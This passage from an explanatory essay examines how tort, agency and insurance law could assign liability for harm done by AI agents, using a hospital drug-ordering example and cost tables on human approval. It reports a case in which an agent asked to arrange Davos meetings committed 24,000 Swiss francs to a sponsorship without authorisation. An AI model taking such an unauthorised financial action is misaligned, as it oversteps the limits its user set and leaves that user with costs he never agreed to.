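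The charger example supports the directive that Europe adopted better than the one it withdrew. The buyer of a charger that explodes can already claim from the manufacturer without proving fault. The withdrawn directive would have helped people prove fault, but a hospital that had taken proper care would still have owed the patient nothing.

### When a machine replaces an employee

Employers already pay for some harms that are not their own fault. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must compensate anyone an employee carelessly injures in the course of her work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised her well. If a human buyer at the hospital had carelessly ordered the unsuitable drug, the hospital would have had to pay.

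Burton and colleagues point out that an employer escapes this liability if it replaces the employee with a machine. Vicarious liability requires that the employee committed a tort, a wrong that entitles the victim to sue. A machine cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. The hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing its buyer with an agent, even if the agent were more dangerous.

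This also gives the hospital a reason to prefer Version A to Version B. If the pharmacist carelessly approves an order, the hospital must pay for her mistake. If the hospital stops asking for her approval, she can't make that mistake, and the patient must show that somebody else was at fault. The patient might be able to show, for example, that the managers were negligent when they removed her, but that is likely to be harder than showing that a pharmacist ignored a leaflet.

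Burton and colleagues propose a law that treats the machine as if it were a person, but only to make its user liable. They want the law to be "tech neutral", favouring people or machines only when one is safer. Stronger claims against manufacturers would not make the law neutral, because deployers would still escape liability by replacing their staff with machines.

Their proposal is narrower than strict liability. A court would ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. The hospital would probably be liable for the agent's order, since a careful buyer would have compared the preservatives. But if the manufacturer had changed the preservative without telling anyone, a human buyer would have been blameless, and the hospital would owe nothing. The comparison is harder when a machine makes a mistake that no human would, though a court could reasonably treat many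 such mistakes as careless.

### An agent that bought a sponsorship

Employers are liable only for what employees do in the course of their work. A delivery driver who takes a slightly longer route is still working, but one who drives off to visit a friend in another city may not be. Lawyers call a minor departure from the job a *detour* and a major one a *frolic*, and the employer is not liable for a frolic.

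AI agents can also go beyond their task. Yao retells a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had authorised the agent to get him into the event, but not to buy a sponsorship.

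Yao suggests that courts use the log of what the user and the agent did to find where the agent departed from its task. If the user directed every step, the agent was just a tool, and the ordinary rules for products apply. If the two planned the work together, Yao draws on the law on contractors and professional advice. If the agent changed its course without checking with the user, Yao turns to the rules on frolics and detours and to strict product liability.

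This approach needs better logs than the hospital's, which do not record the agent's reasons. Yao would require developers to build agents that keep records suitable for an investigation.

Deployers could also use the distinction between frolics and detours as a new excuse. The Assembly committee wondered whether owners of "rogue AI" would claim that it had acted outside its duties. If courts accepted that claim, deployers would escape liability just when their agents behaved most unexpectedly. Victims could not sue the agent instead, as they could an employee who went off on a frolic.

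Lawyers could also draw on agency law, which covers anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses as a model the American rule that a principal is liable for wrongs that are within the agent's actual authority or that the principal later approves. Lawmakers could create a similar rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. That rule alone would not cover an agent that exceeds its authority, but *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a principal may be liable even if the agent departs from instructions. This broader liability seems the better model for AI agents, because otherwise the victim could claim only from the developer, and perhaps not even then.

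Another problem is that an employer's liability depends on control over *how* someone works, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains. A customer who hires a builder to replace a roof and leaves the method to him is usually not liable if he drops a tile on a passer-by. An AI agent that receives a goal and chooses its own means looks more like the builder than like an employee, so a deployer might reduce its liability by giving its agent more autonomy. Courts can prevent this if the test is whether the principal *could* have controlled the agent, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* describes it. Under that test, the hospital could not escape liability by letting its agent choose products freely, because it could have given the agent a fixed list.

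The comparison with employees is also imperfect because employees have duties of their own, and employers can discipline or dismiss them for carelessness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that an AI agent has no duties, so the law must place them on someone else, such as the deployer. Those duties should protect strangers as well as the deployer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns against looking only at whether an agent serves its principal, because agency law also concerns the people the agent deals with. The hospital's agent, for example, did what the hospital wanted by keeping the pharmacy stocked within budget, but a patient was still hurt.

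### What approval is worth to a deployer

Strict liability would avoid most of these questions, because the deployer would pay for every injury its agent caused. Suppose a deployer spends £10,000 a year on having a person approve its agent's actions. Without approval, the yearly chance of an accident that costs the victims £2,000,000 would rise by one percentage point, adding expected harm of 1% × £2,000,000 = £20,000 a year. A strictly liable deployer would keep approval, because dropping it would save £10,000 a year but add £20,000 in expected compensation.

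Under a fault rule, the deployer's choice depends on how often victims can prove their case. If they succeed four times in ten, the deployer expects to pay only £8,000 a year and drops approval. Rules about evidence, like those in the withdrawn European directive, can therefore affect how careful deployers are.

Strict liability works less well if the deployer is poor. A deployer with assets of only £500,000 cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is 1% × £500,000 = £5,000 a year. It drops approval and is £5,000 a year better off. If the accident happens, the deployer goes bankrupt and the victims bear £1,500,000 of their losses. In this example, any deployer with assets of less than £1,000,000 would make the same choice. So would a rich company that ran the agent through a subsidiary with little money.

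Lawmakers could respond by requiring every deployer to insure against the full loss. An insurer that knew the risk would charge a deployer about £20,000 a year more, plus something for its own costs, if no human approved the agent's actions. Even a poor deployer would then keep approval. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether someone is really checking the actions. If it charges every deployer the same premium, a deployer can still save £10,000 by dropping approval, so more people are harmed, even though the insurance compensates them.

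| The deployer's situation | Yearly cost of dropping approval | Yearly saving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full loss | £20,000 | £10,000 | Keeps approval |
| Has only £500,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 | Drops approval |
| Must insure, at a price that reflects the risk | About £20,000 | £10,000 | Keeps approval |
| Must insure, at the same price as everyone else | £0 | £10,000 | Drops approval |

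Burton and colleagues say that motoring is one of very few areas in which English law requires insurance. This existing requirement made it easier for Parliament to decide in 2018 that insurers should pay the victims of automated vehicles, six years before it passed rules on which company is responsible for how such a vehicle drives. Hospitals and offices that use AI agents have no equivalent scheme.

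The revised Product Liability Directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of defective products when the liable company is insolvent. Such a scheme would help the victims, but it would make companies more careful only if those that took greater risks had to contribute more.

### Limits that deployers choose for themselves

In this example, strict liability still leads to a limit on the agent's autonomy, because the deployer keeps human approval when dropping it would be expensive. An insurer might demand further limits, such as a cap on the agent's spending. Liability and direct limits on autonomy can therefore lead to the same arrangement, but under liability the deployer decides which limit to use.

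Strict liability lets the deployer choose its precautions, which is an advantage when the deployer knows more than the legislature. Suppose human approval costs £10,000 a year, and a fixed list of products would prevent the same accidents for £4,000. A deployer under strict liability would switch to the list and save £6,000, but a law requiring human approval would prevent the switch. Or suppose supervisors miss so many errors that approval lowers the chance of an accident by only 0.3 percentage points. Approval would then prevent £6,000 of expected harm at a cost of £10,000, and the deployer would be right to spend the money on something better.

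Strict liability may also discourage companies from selling machines that would save lives. The industry groups that opposed AB 316 warned that it would reduce investment, and that worry is more serious for a law that does impose strict liability. Suppose a carmaker's automated vehicles would kill 10 people a year where human drivers would have killed 30. If the drivers or their insurers would have paid for the 30 deaths, but the carmaker must pay for the 10, it may decide not to sell the vehicles. A bus company that already pays for its drivers' mistakes would have a good reason to switch to them, because it would pay for 10 deaths instead of 30. This supports Burton and colleagues' view that the law should treat deployers of machines much as it treats employers.

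### Harms too large to pay for

Liability gives deployers little reason to prevent a harm far larger than they or their insurers could pay for. Suppose an agent without human approval has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a loss of £50 billion. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, so it would be well worth spending £10,000 on approval to prevent it. But a deployer with £500,000 expects to lose only £5 a year. If the law required £100 million of insurance, the expected payout would be only £1,000 a year. The deployer would drop approval in both cases. A law that required approval, or barred the agent from the most dangerous actions, would work better.

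Direct limits may also be better for harms that nobody can undo. Damages can pay for dialysis without restoring a patient's kidneys, and few people would agree to die for the amount a court awards for a death. If compensation is less than what victims lose, even strict liability gives deployers too little reason to take care.

Other harms never lead to a payment. An agent might cost a million people £5 each, and hardly any of them would sue. A victim may also discover the harm too late to claim. Under the European directive, the right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

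These are strong reasons to limit the most dangerous machines directly, but they do not depend on a responsibility gap. The victims of the £50 billion loss would go uncompensated even if someone were clearly to blame.

### What a payment leaves open

A payment under strict liability makes nobody culpable, so it leaves Danaher's retribution gap as wide as before.

Victims may not get an explanation either. A lawsuit can produce one, and the European directive lets a court order a company to present its evidence in an easily understood form. But companies often settle before trial, as Uber did with Elaine Herzberg's family. Strict liability may make explanations rarer, because a victim who does not have to prove fault has less need to find out what the company did. Lawmakers who want victims to get answers would have to require deployers to investigate injuries and tell the victims what they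 find, as the hospital's board could promise to do.

Liability law helps least when a state causes the harm, especially in war. Dillon Angulo could sue Tesla in Florida, but the families of the children killed in Minab have little prospect of suing the United States. States generally have immunity in other countries' courts, and American law excludes claims over combat in wartime. Even if a government did pay, the money would come from taxpayers, and the officers who chose the weapon or approved the target would lose nothing. The families could also be paid without learning who decided to strike the school or why.
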